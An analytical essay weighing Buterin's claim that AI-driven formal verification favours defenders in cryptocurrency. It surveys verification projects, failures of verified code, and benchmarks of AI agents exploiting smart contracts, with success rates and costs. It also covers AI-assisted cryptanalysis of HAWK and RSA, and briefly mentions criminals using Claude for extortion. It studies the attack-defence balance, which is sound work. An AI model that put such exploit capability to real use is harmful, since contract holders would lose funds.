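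Buterin also cites efforts to verify consensus protocols, the rules by which validators agree on blocks, and work on Vyper and Verity, two languages for writing smart contracts. He concedes that it is hard to write a full statement of what a consensus protocol should do, and that ten provably identical versions of the EVM could share a fatal flaw. He thinks such a shared flaw is much less likely than a fatal flaw in one of today's versions.

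The Ethereum Foundation has published a list of what users still have to trust after one such proof, which concerns parts of SP1, a system that produces certificates for RISC-V programs. Users have to trust the official description of how RISC-V processors behave, the tools that translate this description and SP1's own rules into Lean, and the theorem statements and their assumptions. The list is much shorter than SP1's code, and other people use and check some of its items, such as the RISC-V description. A mistake in any item could still make the proof worthless.

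### From one microkernel to 123 libraries

Until recently, very few programs were worth the labour of proving them correct. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls everything else. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

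In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. They had produced the proofs in a few weeks using Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a response to AI that can now easily find and exploit bugs.

The project started from existing tests. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any crash it. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to part of a library. The researchers turned each test into a theorem stating that no input can make this small program crash. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, checked them.

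EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these test programs, compiled for RISC-V and running in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. Under these conditions, each program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could try only a tiny fraction of them.

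The guarantee covers only the parts of a library that the test calls. It also doesn't rule out wrong answers unless the test checks for them, so a library that misread every file could still satisfy its theorem if it never crashed.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data. Google's service tests these libraries continuously, so this is good evidence that trying to prove that code has no bugs exposes ones that testing a sample of inputs misses.

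The contrast between 20 person-years and a few weeks is impressive but slightly misleading, because the seL4 team proved that their code does everything its specification requires, which is a much stronger result than proving that code never crashes. The closest equivalent in the newer project is a side result that OpenNET also describes, a proof that the zlib code in Linux follows the published standard for the format. On the other hand, the seL4 team designed their program for verification, while most of the libraries' developers never expected anyone to prove anything about their code.

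Other groups are extending the work. *Pre-QED* (2026) draws on the proofs that Anthropic and Theorem made public, and its researchers have released a set of open challenges. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that the two security companies believe is the first published one to cover an entire Linux program compiled for x86, the processor family in most personal computers and servers. The x86 work matters because a proof about a library's RISC-V version does not apply to the x86 version that most people run.

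Software that does several things at once remains a large gap in verification. Two threads can interleave their steps in an enormous number of ways, but the 239 proofs assume there is only one thread. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that the hardest challenges of this sort are unsolved, and that its automatic tool also has to skip more than 9,600 functions written to work with many types of data.

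Some parts of a cryptocurrency are easier to verify than others. A smart contract is small and runs one step at a time, so current methods suit it well. A Bitcoin or Ethereum client is much harder, though still within reach, because it has to exchange data with many other computers while checking blocks. Category Labs, which has been verifying software for the Monad blockchain since early 2025, has already covered some of the concurrent features it considered riskiest.

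### How verified software has failed

Buterin devotes a long part of his essay to cases in which proofs made systems seem safer than they were. One of the oldest is an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt messages without the key could also factor a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. Since factoring is hard, the scheme seemed very safe.

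The same fact breaks the scheme if an attacker can get the key's owner to decrypt something. To encrypt a message *m*, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*. An attacker can pick a random *m*, send its square, and receive a number *r* with the same square. Each square normally has four roots, so half the time *r* is neither *m* nor −*m*. In that case *n* divides (*r* − *m*)(*r* + *m*) without dividing either factor, and the greatest common divisor of *r* − *m* and *n* is one of the secret primes. The proof was correct, but it assumed an attacker who could only look at messages.

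The C compiler CompCert is a more recent case. Its developers proved that it translates programs faithfully, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale verification. In 2011, researchers nonetheless found that it could generate an instruction containing the number −44,432 in a field that holds nothing below −32,768. The developers had left that limit out of their description of the processor because they assumed a later tool would catch such numbers. In a variant of CompCert, a mistake in the step that prints the finished code turned the instruction "nand" into "and". The proof had not covered that mistake, and researchers found it by testing the compiler on randomly generated programs.

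In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that a verified cryptographic signature library from the security company Cryspen produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different computers. The fault was in code for certain ARM processors, and nobody had finished verifying that code. In another of Cryspen's cryptographic libraries, a malformed message could crash the program because a function did not handle the error properly.

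Buterin sorts the failures of verified code into two groups. In the first, the developers had verified only part of the system, and the rest was worse than they thought. In the second, they had forgotten to specify something important. He adds a third possibility, from the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, that the specification itself is wrong.

Hardware can also undermine a proof about software. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the numbers it is processing, and an attacker who measures it over many operations can sometimes work out the private key. Researchers have proved some designs secure against this, but their proofs assume a mathematical model of what the attacker can measure, and real chips leak information in ways the models omit. This is a particular concern for hardware wallets, because a thief may get hold of one.

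Another experiment makes the record look better for Buterin than this list suggests. A researcher quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) ran a Lean-verified program 105 million times to look for errors. The verified part produced no memory errors. Both bugs found were outside what the proofs covered, and one was in the supporting code that runs every Lean program. The CompCert and Cryspen bugs were also just outside what had been proved. Proofs seem to be very reliable about the statements they establish, and developers run into trouble when they assume those statements cover more.

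That record comes mostly from experts who spent years on a few programs and thought hard about each specification. It may not hold for a company that asks an AI to verify all its software in a few days.

### Saxe's objections

On 6 October 2026, the security researcher Joshua Saxe published *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, an essay disputing the idea that better AI will eventually make software secure. It does not mention cryptocurrency, but it bears directly on Buterin's long-term claim because it allows for AI of any ability.

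His main point is that whether something is a bug often depends on what people want, and people do not write all of that down. He imagines a hospital database where only doctors with US citizenship may see patient records, but the program also lets in nurse practitioners who are citizens. If the rule appears nowhere in the code or documents, no AI can tell that this is a mistake, however intelligent it is. Somebody has to say whether it is, and may have to make a decision they had never considered.

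Buterin makes nearly the same point. He writes that "correct" means matching human intentions, and that no proof can establish correctness in the ordinary sense because nobody can put those intentions into a computer in full. As a remedy he proposes redundancy, in which developers express what they want in several ways, as tests, data types and theorems, and let the computer check that these agree. He suggests asking ten friends to list properties the program should have and testing it against every list.

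This should catch many omissions, but only to the extent that the lists are independent. If three people each have an independent 20% chance of forgetting a property, all three will forget it less than 1% of the time. If all three ask the same AI model for suggestions, the chance may stay close to 20%. A property that nobody in the field has recognised as important will be missing from every list. Buterin mentions that Ethereum's developers learned only through painful experience how important it is to resist denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system to stop it working.

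Saxe next objects that a proof depends on its assumptions. He describes a program proven unable to leak secrets or change protected files when it runs safe data. The program downloads its data from trusted websites. If an attacker takes over one of these sites, the data is no longer safe and the proof, though still valid, no longer applies.

Many smart contracts are in this position. For example, a contract might lend up to 80% of the value of a borrower's deposit, using a price supplied from outside the blockchain. Its developers could prove that no loan ever exceeds 80% of the deposit's reported value. But if someone manipulates the reported price to ten times the true one, a borrower can deposit tokens worth $100, borrow $800 without breaking the proven limit, and never repay it.

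He also argues that modern programs belong to systems spread across many organisations that do not show one another their code. No one can see the whole system, so no one can verify it without dangerous simplifications. This is a serious problem for exchanges and for services that move assets between blockchains. It applies less to the core of Bitcoin or Ethereum. Those networks run on thousands of strangers' computers, but the client software is public and everyone is supposed to enforce the same rules. A researcher can study all the main clients and model a stranger's computer as one that may send anything.

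Finally, Saxe points out that many devastating attacks do not need a bug. An AI could persuade people to hand over their passwords and card details, then use them to buy more computing power and spread. Against this, formal verification can only limit what a stolen password can do.

Saxe still wants defenders to fix as many bugs as they can. He thinks they could now make it quite expensive for attackers to find a bug first, especially in code that many other programs depend on. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reach a similar position in *The proof is in the spec*. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, including for blockchains, so they have a commercial interest in praising the method. They say that AI combined with formal methods finds bugs very effectively, but that a run left entirely to AI does not yet show whether the code is correct. As proofs become cheaper to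 produce, the difficulty now lies in choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make.

### How much of the claim survives

Buterin is right that defenders do not have to outspend attackers forever. Once the corrected token contract has been proved, an attacker with a thousand times more computing power still cannot create tokens through a transfer, unless the proof's assumptions are wrong. The defender does the proof once, and it holds until somebody changes the code. Saxe's examples are consistent with this, because in each one the attacker has to exploit something the proof does not cover.

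The claim also holds best where Buterin most wants to use it. People can write down exactly what a signature check or an EVM instruction should do. Buterin predicts that AI will by default produce a great deal of careless code, and that software will divide into a small "secure core", which developers verify thoroughly, and insecure outer parts with as few permissions as possible. Ethereum would be one such core, and so would the central part of an operating system.

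The division is harder to achieve for cryptocurrency than for most software. An insecure photo editor can do little damage if it can access only photos. But the outer parts of Ethereum include the websites that prepare transactions and the wallet screens that describe them, and a single misleading description can cause a user to lose all their funds. The core would therefore have to include wallet software and the display that shows people what they are signing. Their specifications would have to include something like "the user understands what this will do", which nobody can formalise.

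Bitcoin software is harder to prove correct because Bitcoin's rules are in effect whatever most clients enforce. Developers could prove that a new client behaves exactly like the existing one, but the new client would then have the same flaws. To do better, they would have to write an independent specification and persuade others to accept it as the definition of Bitcoin.

The theory gives less support to Buterin's position on the next two years. Trying to prove the 123 libraries safe exposed hundreds of bugs, and an attacker can try the same on any public code. The attacker can stop at the first useful bug, while the defender has to fix them all, finish the proof and get people to install the result. Easier verification could therefore help attackers before it helps defenders, at least for programs whose developers are slow to start using it.

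## AI attacks on crypto software: controlled tests and recorded thefts

Smart contracts are a good place to check whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because their code is public and they hold money directly. Researchers can also test attacks on them without risking real money. They copy a blockchain as it stood just before a real theft and have an AI agent (a language model that can run tools and act on the results) attack the copy. If the agent ends up with more coins than it started with, it has found a working attack, and the gain is how much the attack is worth.

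Researchers have run several controlled tests of AI attacks on crypto software since mid-2025. Success rates range from 0% to over 70%, and much of the variation seems to come from how much help the AI agents had.

### The tests of 2025

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built A1, a system that gives a language model six tools for reading contracts and testing attacks. They picked 36 thefts from April 2021 to April 2025 and had six models attempt each one twice. In each attempt, a model could test up to five versions of its attack and learn from the failures. At least one model succeeded in 26 of the 36 cases. On the 27 cases from an existing benchmark, A1 succeeded in 17 (63%), compared with 10 for a conventional testing tool.

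The strongest model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average cost of $3.59. The weakest succeeded in about one run in six, for ten cents or less. The successful attacks were worth $9.33 million in total, but $8.59 million of that came from a single case.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, from a research programme at Anthropic, published a larger test called SCONE-bench in December 2025. Ten models attacked 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025, with up to eight attempts per contract and an hour for each. Together, the models broke 207 contracts (51%).

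A model may reproduce an old theft from its training data, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together broke 19 of them, for $4.6 million. A year earlier, models had broken only 2% of such contracts.

Xiao and colleagues also calculated that the sum the best models could steal was doubling every 1.3 months. This trend is fragile because two contracts made up 92% of the value, so a model that solved one of them would look far more dangerous than one that solved ten of the others. The rise from 2% to 56% is better evidence of progress.

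### EVMbench and the 110 failed attempts

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test of AI agents that the company built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm. The test uses 117 serious flaws that specialists found in 40 audits of smart contract code. Agents find, repair and exploit the flaws in three separate tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on exploitation, compared with 33% for GPT-5, which is about six months older. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that the best scores at launch were 45.6% for finding flaws and 41.5% for repairing them.

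The exploitation score is less alarming than it looks. The agents attacked fresh copies of contracts on an otherwise empty blockchain, without the many other contracts that a contract in real use interacts with. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts, reviewed the flaws and concluded that at least four of those labelled high severity cannot be exploited in practice. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) adds that about 36 of the 40 audits dated from before August 2025, so the answers could have been in the models' training data.

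To rule this out, Peng and colleagues collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, when every model they tested had already been released. The best agent found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade (65%). They then had five agents try to exploit all 22 contracts, with six hours for each attempt. None of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents spent most of their time reading code. Some gave up after repeated failures, and others could not combine the necessary steps in the right order.

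This seems to conflict with SCONE-bench, where an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, broke 13 of 20 recent contracts. The test conditions may explain the difference. Xiao and colleagues gave each agent a million coins, details of the contract's balances, a tool for finding the best route between currencies, and several attempts. The agents in the later test had to gather the information and tokens themselves. The models of early 2026 could probably work out the central idea of many attacks but struggled with the logistics.

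That would reassure defenders only a little, since a criminal can write the missing tools once and reuse them. One of the three researchers also works at BlockSec, a security firm with a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that AI cannot yet replace human auditors.

### Repair is the weakest skill

The newest full test, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026), used 541 thefts from 2020 to 2026 and gave agents 30 minutes per task. In the exploitation task, agents knew from the start what type of flaw the contract had and which function contained it, so the score measures skill at building an attack after somebody has found the weakness. Each agent earned credit for the share of the real thief's profit it reproduced.

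GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% on finding flaws, 43.7% on exploiting them and 23.4% on repairing them. Exploitation cost $2.39 in computing per case, or less than $500 for all 200 cases. The model's attacks in those cases were worth $57.4 million in total.

The models probably score higher at finding flaws because some of the thefts were in their training data. Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.3% of flaws in older cases but 20.9% in thefts from 2025 onwards, which the researchers treat as too recent to be in that data. Its exploitation score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%.

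The repair scores matter most for Buterin's argument. A repair counted only if it blocked the original attack and still let earlier honest transactions through. GPT-5.5's repairs blocked the attack in 48% of cases, but about half of those repairs also broke something for ordinary users. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 99% of the attacks but passed the full test only 1% of the time, because its repairs tended to shut out everyone.

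Cheap models were also much better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% on exploitation at 37 cents a case, not far behind GPT-5.5, but only 7.4% on repair. On these figures, using a weaker model to save money would lose a defender most of the benefit but an attacker little of it.

A contract's own developers might do better than 23%. According to Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 repaired 90% of the flaws in EVMbench when told which mechanism was broken. Huang and colleagues gave their agents similar hints, so hints alone do not explain the difference. They also checked each repair against real users' past transactions, which may have exposed damage that EVMbench's tests missed.

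The quality of the repair would have made no difference for 388 of the 541 robbed contracts (72%), because their code could not be changed after launch. The other 153 let an administrator replace the code.

| Test | Cases | Finding | Exploiting | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Zhou, 2025 | 27 past thefts | Not scored separately | 63% | Not tested |
| Xiao and colleagues, December 2025 | 34 thefts after training ended | Not scored separately | 56%, three models combined | Not tested |
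| OpenAI, February 2026 | 117 flaws from audits (120 at launch) | 45.6% | 71% | 41.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 thefts of early 2026 | 65% | 0% | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | 541 past thefts | 37.5% | 43.7%, with the flaw's location given | 23.4% |

### Newer models, and 271 flaws in Firefox

None of these tests includes the strongest models of spring or late 2026. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a step-change over earlier models. They were most worried by its ability to combine several weaknesses into a complete attack, a skill the agents in the 110 failed attempts lacked. Epoch AI, a research group, also rates the April version of Mythos Preview as much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

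The trend has continued. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range yet built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or programs can practise attacks. This one contains no smart contracts, so the result can't be converted into a score on any of the tests above. But a model that can break into a whole network should also be better at attacking a contract that depends on several others, so the scores in the table are best read as minimum estimates of what AI can do.

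Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to a programme called Project Glasswing, hoping that careful distribution would limit the danger. This gave defenders only a partial head start. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted in May that the UK institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding flaws, and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. Mythos remained better at turning flaws into attacks.

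Mozilla is the prominent example of a defender using such a model. In spring 2026, a search of its Firefox browser with Claude Mythos reportedly found 271 vulnerabilities, a large number for a program that security researchers had examined for two decades. The result fits the optimism about bug-finding that Buterin shares with Mozilla.

The count alone doesn't show how close Mozilla is to finding every flaw, because that depends on how many remain. A second, independent search would give an estimate. If it found 100 flaws and 90 were already among the 271, the first search would have caught about 90% of all flaws, for a total of around 300. If only 30 of the 100 were already known, the total would be around 900. Such estimates tend to be too low, because two searches with similar models are likely to miss the same flaws.

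Firefox also has advantages that a smart contract lacks. One organisation maintains it and can send a corrected version to its users within days.

Human auditors are still needed. In November 2026, the audit firm Dedaub tested AI agents on code from eight of its own audits, without showing them its staff's reports. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* covers both what the agents caught and what they missed. Dedaub sells audits, so it has an incentive to publicise the misses.

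### When a search pays

Gervais and Zhou worked out who can afford to search for flaws when attackers and defenders have the same AI. Suppose a fraction *ρ* of contracts have a flaw worth *V* dollars to a thief, a scan costs *c*, and attacker and defender are equally likely to find the flaw first. The attacker's expected profit per scan is *ρV*/2 − *c*, so attackers break even when *V* = 2*c*/*ρ*. If a scan costs $3 and one contract in a thousand is flawed, the break-even value is $6,000.

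The defender in this model is an outside researcher who reports the flaw for a bounty, typically 10% of the sum at risk. The researcher therefore needs $60,000 at stake, ten times as much as a thief. For contracts holding between $6,000 and $60,000, only a thief has a financial reason to look. Success widens the thief's advantage, because a $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, while the matching $10,000 bounty pays for 3,300.

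In the model, a scan always finds the flaw if one exists. If each side instead finds it 54% of the time, as o3-pro did, and their results are independent, the thresholds rise to about $7,600 and $76,000. The ratio between them stays the same, even if AI gets cheaper, because both thresholds then fall by the same proportion.

The ratio depends on who the defender is, and the economics are bad for people who live on bounties but favourable for developers who check their own contracts. Those developers stand to lose the full *V*, and they can scan before launch, when they have nobody to race. On the same assumptions, and if a thief would otherwise have found the flaw, they break even at *c*/*ρ*, or $3,000, which is half the attacker's threshold.

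The labour of reviewing findings could remove that advantage. A simulated profit shows that an attacker's AI has succeeded, so no person has to review its failures. A developer whose tool lists suspected flaws has to read through them. If each scan takes an hour of a programmer's time at $100, the developer's threshold rises from $3,000 to $103,000. Tools like A1, which report only attacks that work, avoid most of this cost but miss flaws they cannot turn into a profit.

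Xiao and colleagues searched real contracts for new flaws but carried out the attacks only in simulation. They selected 2,849 recent contracts on Binance Smart Chain, a blockchain that runs Ethereum-style contracts, that each had at least $1,000 of funds available for trading and no known flaw. Scanning them with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, and found two new flaws worth $3,694 together. After paying for the scan, a thief would have made $218, while a researcher on a 10% bounty would have earned $369 and lost more than $3,100 overall.

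Finding a flaw may do little to help defenders. The researchers wrote to the developers of the first contract and got no answer. While they were arranging a rescue with a volunteer security group, an anonymous well-meaning hacker took the money out and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the second contract. Four days after the AI found the flaw in that contract, a thief used it to steal about $1,000.

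Speed matters too. For the thefts where Gervais and Zhou could date the flaw, they estimated that o3-pro would have found it before the thief struck 46.5% of the time if it had started immediately, 27% after a day's delay and 21% after a week's. (Their abstract gives a steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but only the second range allows for scans that find nothing.)

Subsidies could help with contracts that nobody is paid to check. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to defensive security work when it launched EVMbench. At $3 a scan, the credits would cover more than three million contracts, although OpenAI intends them for open-source software and critical infrastructure in general. Someone would still have to find the developers and persuade them to act.

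### The thefts of 2026

The most dramatic figure for 2026 is Blockaid's incident count, as reported by iProUP. A six-month total 240% higher than a full year's would mean that incidents were arriving almost seven times as often.

The sample from Peng and colleagues is also consistent with a high rate of theft. They found 22 thefts between mid-February and early March, about one a day, even though they counted only those with a single serious flaw and code they could obtain. DeFiHackLabs, the volunteer archive behind several of the tests, had reproduced 690 thefts since 2020, or about two a week. The two collections follow different rules, so this comparison can only hint at an increase.

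Counts vary widely with the definition of an incident. Gervais and Zhou say that communities like DeFiHackLabs track more than 10,000 hacks. A company that improves its monitoring, or starts to include failed attacks, can report a steep rise even if thefts have not increased. Blockaid also sells protection against such incidents.

Dollar totals have the opposite weakness, because a few huge thefts dominate them. Among the cases that Huang and colleagues priced, the median theft was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. The largest, at $513 million, made up nearly half of the $1.1 billion total. In April 2026, thieves reportedly took about $606 million in 12 attacks, an average of $50 million, or roughly a thousand times the median in Huang and colleagues' data. The April total gives almost no indication of whether ordinary thefts had become more common.

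Losses differ greatly among the four kinds of failure. None of the thefts named here involved breaking the mathematics of signatures or hashes. Of the smart contract cases, Huang and colleagues attribute 32% to errors in a contract's own accounting, 23% to manipulated prices, 18% to missing access controls, 17% to unchecked inputs and 9% to re-entrancy.

Contract flaws probably account for a small share of total dollar losses. Gervais and Zhou cite the tracker DefiLlama's figure of $11.59 billion in losses, about ten times the sum of the 541 cases. DefiLlama also counts thefts through stolen keys and deception, which probably explains much of the difference. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by getting its staff to approve a transaction that looked routine on their screens. The contract tests leave out such cases. Xiao and colleagues removed thefts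 that relied on deception or stolen keys because their agents had no way to attempt them.

### Which thefts involved AI

A blockchain records every transaction in a theft but not how the thief prepared it. The thief searches for the flaw on their own computer, and an attack written by an AI model can produce the same transactions as one written by a person.

| Case | Kind of failure | Reported loss | Evidence about AI |
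|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer, a trading application, November 2025 | Smart contract | Over $120 million | Xiao and colleagues mention none |
| Fee contract in the Binance Smart Chain scan, October 2025 | Smart contract | About $1,000 | An AI had found the flaw four days earlier; the thief's method is unknown |
| Coldcard, 2026 | Wallet | Nearly $100 million | An AI tool found the fault in eight minutes; this does not show how the thieves found it |
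| Liquid, 2026 | A separate network linked to Bitcoin; cause unclear | Not given by iProUP | Presumed by iProUP |
| LNP2PBot, 2026 | Closure of a trading service; iProUP reports no theft | None given | Presumed by iProUP |
| Twelve attacks of April 2026 | Not broken down | About $606 million | None in the total itself |

Nobody has shown that the thief used AI in any of the cases in the table. iProUP lists Coldcard, Liquid and LNP2PBot as signs of AI's effect on crypto security but offers no evidence for any of them. Coldcard is the most plausible of the three, because the faulty code had been public for five years without a theft on this scale, and an AI tool could find the fault almost at once. But a patient person could also have found the one-word mistake, and the theft would have looked the same.

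Investigators have caught criminals using AI in other fields, and the way they caught them explains the gap. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, collects several examples. Anthropic discovered that an extortionist was using Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much ransom to demand. Ukraine's cyber emergency team found Russian malware that queried a language model while it ran. Anthropic could see its customer's activity, and the malware left evidence on the victim's machine. If a thief runs a downloadable model at home and then sends one transaction to a contract, no AI company can see the activity and no evidence of AI use is left on a victim's machine.

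The true share of AI-aided thefts could therefore be much higher than the proven share. It could also be lower than headlines imply, since journalists and security vendors can call a theft AI-driven without proof. By late 2026, skilled thieves were very likely using AI at least to read code, given how many ordinary programmers did. It is harder to tell how many thefts would have failed without it.

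### Comparing the tests with the thefts

Cheaper scanning should show up in theft statistics even if its role in any single case can't be proven. As the cost of a scan falls, contracts holding less money become worth attacking, so the number of thefts should rise and the typical sum stolen should shrink. Thieves should also find more flaws in old code that people had stopped checking. Blockaid's count fits the predicted rise in thefts, and the Coldcard case fits the prediction about old code. Testing whether the typical sum has shrunk would require the median theft for each month, which neither the Blockaid figure nor the April total provides.

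In a controlled test, GPT-5 searched 2,849 new contracts and found less than $4,000 to steal. Even a hundred times that sum would be under 0.1% of what thieves reportedly took in April. Large losses come instead from heavily used contracts, widely sold wallets and companies with many customers. EVMbench acknowledges that heavily used contracts get far more scrutiny than the ones in its test. The tests are therefore most informative about small and neglected targets, and higher scores need not mean proportionally higher losses.

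Neither kind of evidence includes successful defences. If a developer's AI finds a flaw before launch, no theft enters the records and no researcher can add the case to a benchmark. Even the $2,500 that the anonymous hacker rescued appears in no total of losses. The tests built on past thefts use only contracts that defenders had failed to protect, so a score of 50% does not mean that AI can break half of all contracts. In the only scan of contracts without known flaws, AI could break two of 2,849.

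Thefts could rise even as security improves. If AI led people to launch ten times as many contracts and halved the chance that each one had an exploitable flaw, thefts would increase fivefold even though the average contract was safer. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to count thefts per contract or per dollar held, and few of the published figures allow that.

Buterin's optimism concerns the long-term balance between attack and defence, which is harder to assess. The essay on Schneier's site describes how defence might develop: AI would first help researchers find flaws, then repair software automatically before release, and finally let networks fix themselves without waiting for the manufacturer. It presents all of this as speculation. Self-repair would do little for contracts that nobody can change, which made up 72% of those robbed, though future developers could check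 their code more thoroughly before making it permanent.

Almost all the contracts in these tests date from before developers could cheaply use AI to attack their own code, let alone to prove it correct. Thieves will keep finding flaws in these older contracts for years, however secure new code becomes. A better test of Buterin's claim would compare the share of funds stolen from contracts launched from 2027 onwards with the share stolen from older ones.

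## AI and the mathematics behind wallets

An AI found a serious flaw in a new signature scheme six weeks before Buterin called the chance of a break in Bitcoin's hash functions or proof of work "tiny". More results followed in the autumn. By early December, governments and browser makers were reacting to a reported weakness in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind wallet signatures.

Bitcoin relies mainly on the hash function SHA-256, and Ethereum on Keccak-256. Users of both sign their payments with the same elliptic curve, secp256k1. Hashes and curves use very different mathematics, so an advance in attacking curves need not weaken hashes.

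### How much work it takes to find a private key

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a finite set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. The curve secp256k1 has about 2^256 points. A private key is a number *k*, and the public key is the point *P* that results from adding a fixed point *G* to itself *k* times.

A thief who knows *P* can find *k* without trying every possible value. They calculate *aG* + *bP* for many pairs of numbers *a* and *b* until two different pairs give the same point. If *aG* + *bP* = *a′G* + *b′P*, then *k* = (*a* − *a′*)/(*b′* − *b*), with the division done modulo the number of points. The number of pairs needed should be roughly the square root of the number of points, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. The curve has about 2^256 points, and the square root of 2^256 is 2^128, so cryptographers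 say the curve has 128 bits of security.

A machine running a trillion steps a second would take about 10^19 years to complete 2^128 steps. If an attack halved the key strength to 64 bits, the same machine would need about seven months. Nobody has published such an attack on secp256k1, so this is only an illustration.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break elliptic-curve signatures if anyone built a large enough one. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) attributes the scheme to an international team that included researchers at Leiden and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

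Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview improved on the best known attack. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. It was supervised by one researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and who mostly gave general advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

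HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly speaking, the public key describes a simple grid in disguised form, and the private key lets its holder recover the simple form. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the grid, but had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. Two copies of the AI investigated. One rejected the idea too early, the other made it work, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack was sound.

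| Case | Work before | Time at a trillion steps a second | Work after | Time at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 128 bits of security, halved | 2^128 steps | About 10^19 years | 2^64 steps | About seven months |
| HAWK-256, Anthropic's figures | 2^64 steps | About seven months | 2^38 steps | About a quarter of a second |

HAWK-256, the smallest version, lost 26 of its 64 bits of security, which cuts the work of an attack by a factor of 67 million. The quarter of a second is also hypothetical, because a step in this attack is more complicated than a guess. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) reports that the demonstration runs in a few hours against a weakened version that the designers released as a challenge. The larger versions meant for real use remain impractical to attack.

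The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. They withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

No one's coins depended on HAWK, and the attack does not carry over to elliptic curves or even to the other lattice schemes under consideration. The result is worrying mainly because of how the AI got it. Cryptography Engineering points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools experts already had. Elliptic curves should be a harder target for that approach, because cryptographers have studied them since the 1980s. But the same post argues that too few people have worked on even the older public-key problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

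### Two factoring records

RSA is an older public-key system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. Researchers measure progress in factoring with a published list of challenge numbers. Eric Lu factored one of them, RSA-260, on 3 September 2026. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) notes that the previous record had stood since February 2020. PostQuantum.com reported that RSA-896 was factored 16 days after RSA-260, with Claude's help.

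The second jump was smaller than the names suggest, because RSA-260 is named for its 260 decimal digits (862 bits) and RSA-896 for its 896 bits. *New RSA number factored* puts the security of an 862-bit key at about 74 bits. The same standard estimate gives about 75 bits for RSA-896, making it two to three times as hard to factor. A 2048-bit key, a common size, would take about 90 billion times as much work as RSA-260. Both records were within reach of the best published factoring method given enough computing power, so they don't imply that anyone has found a new weakness in RSA.

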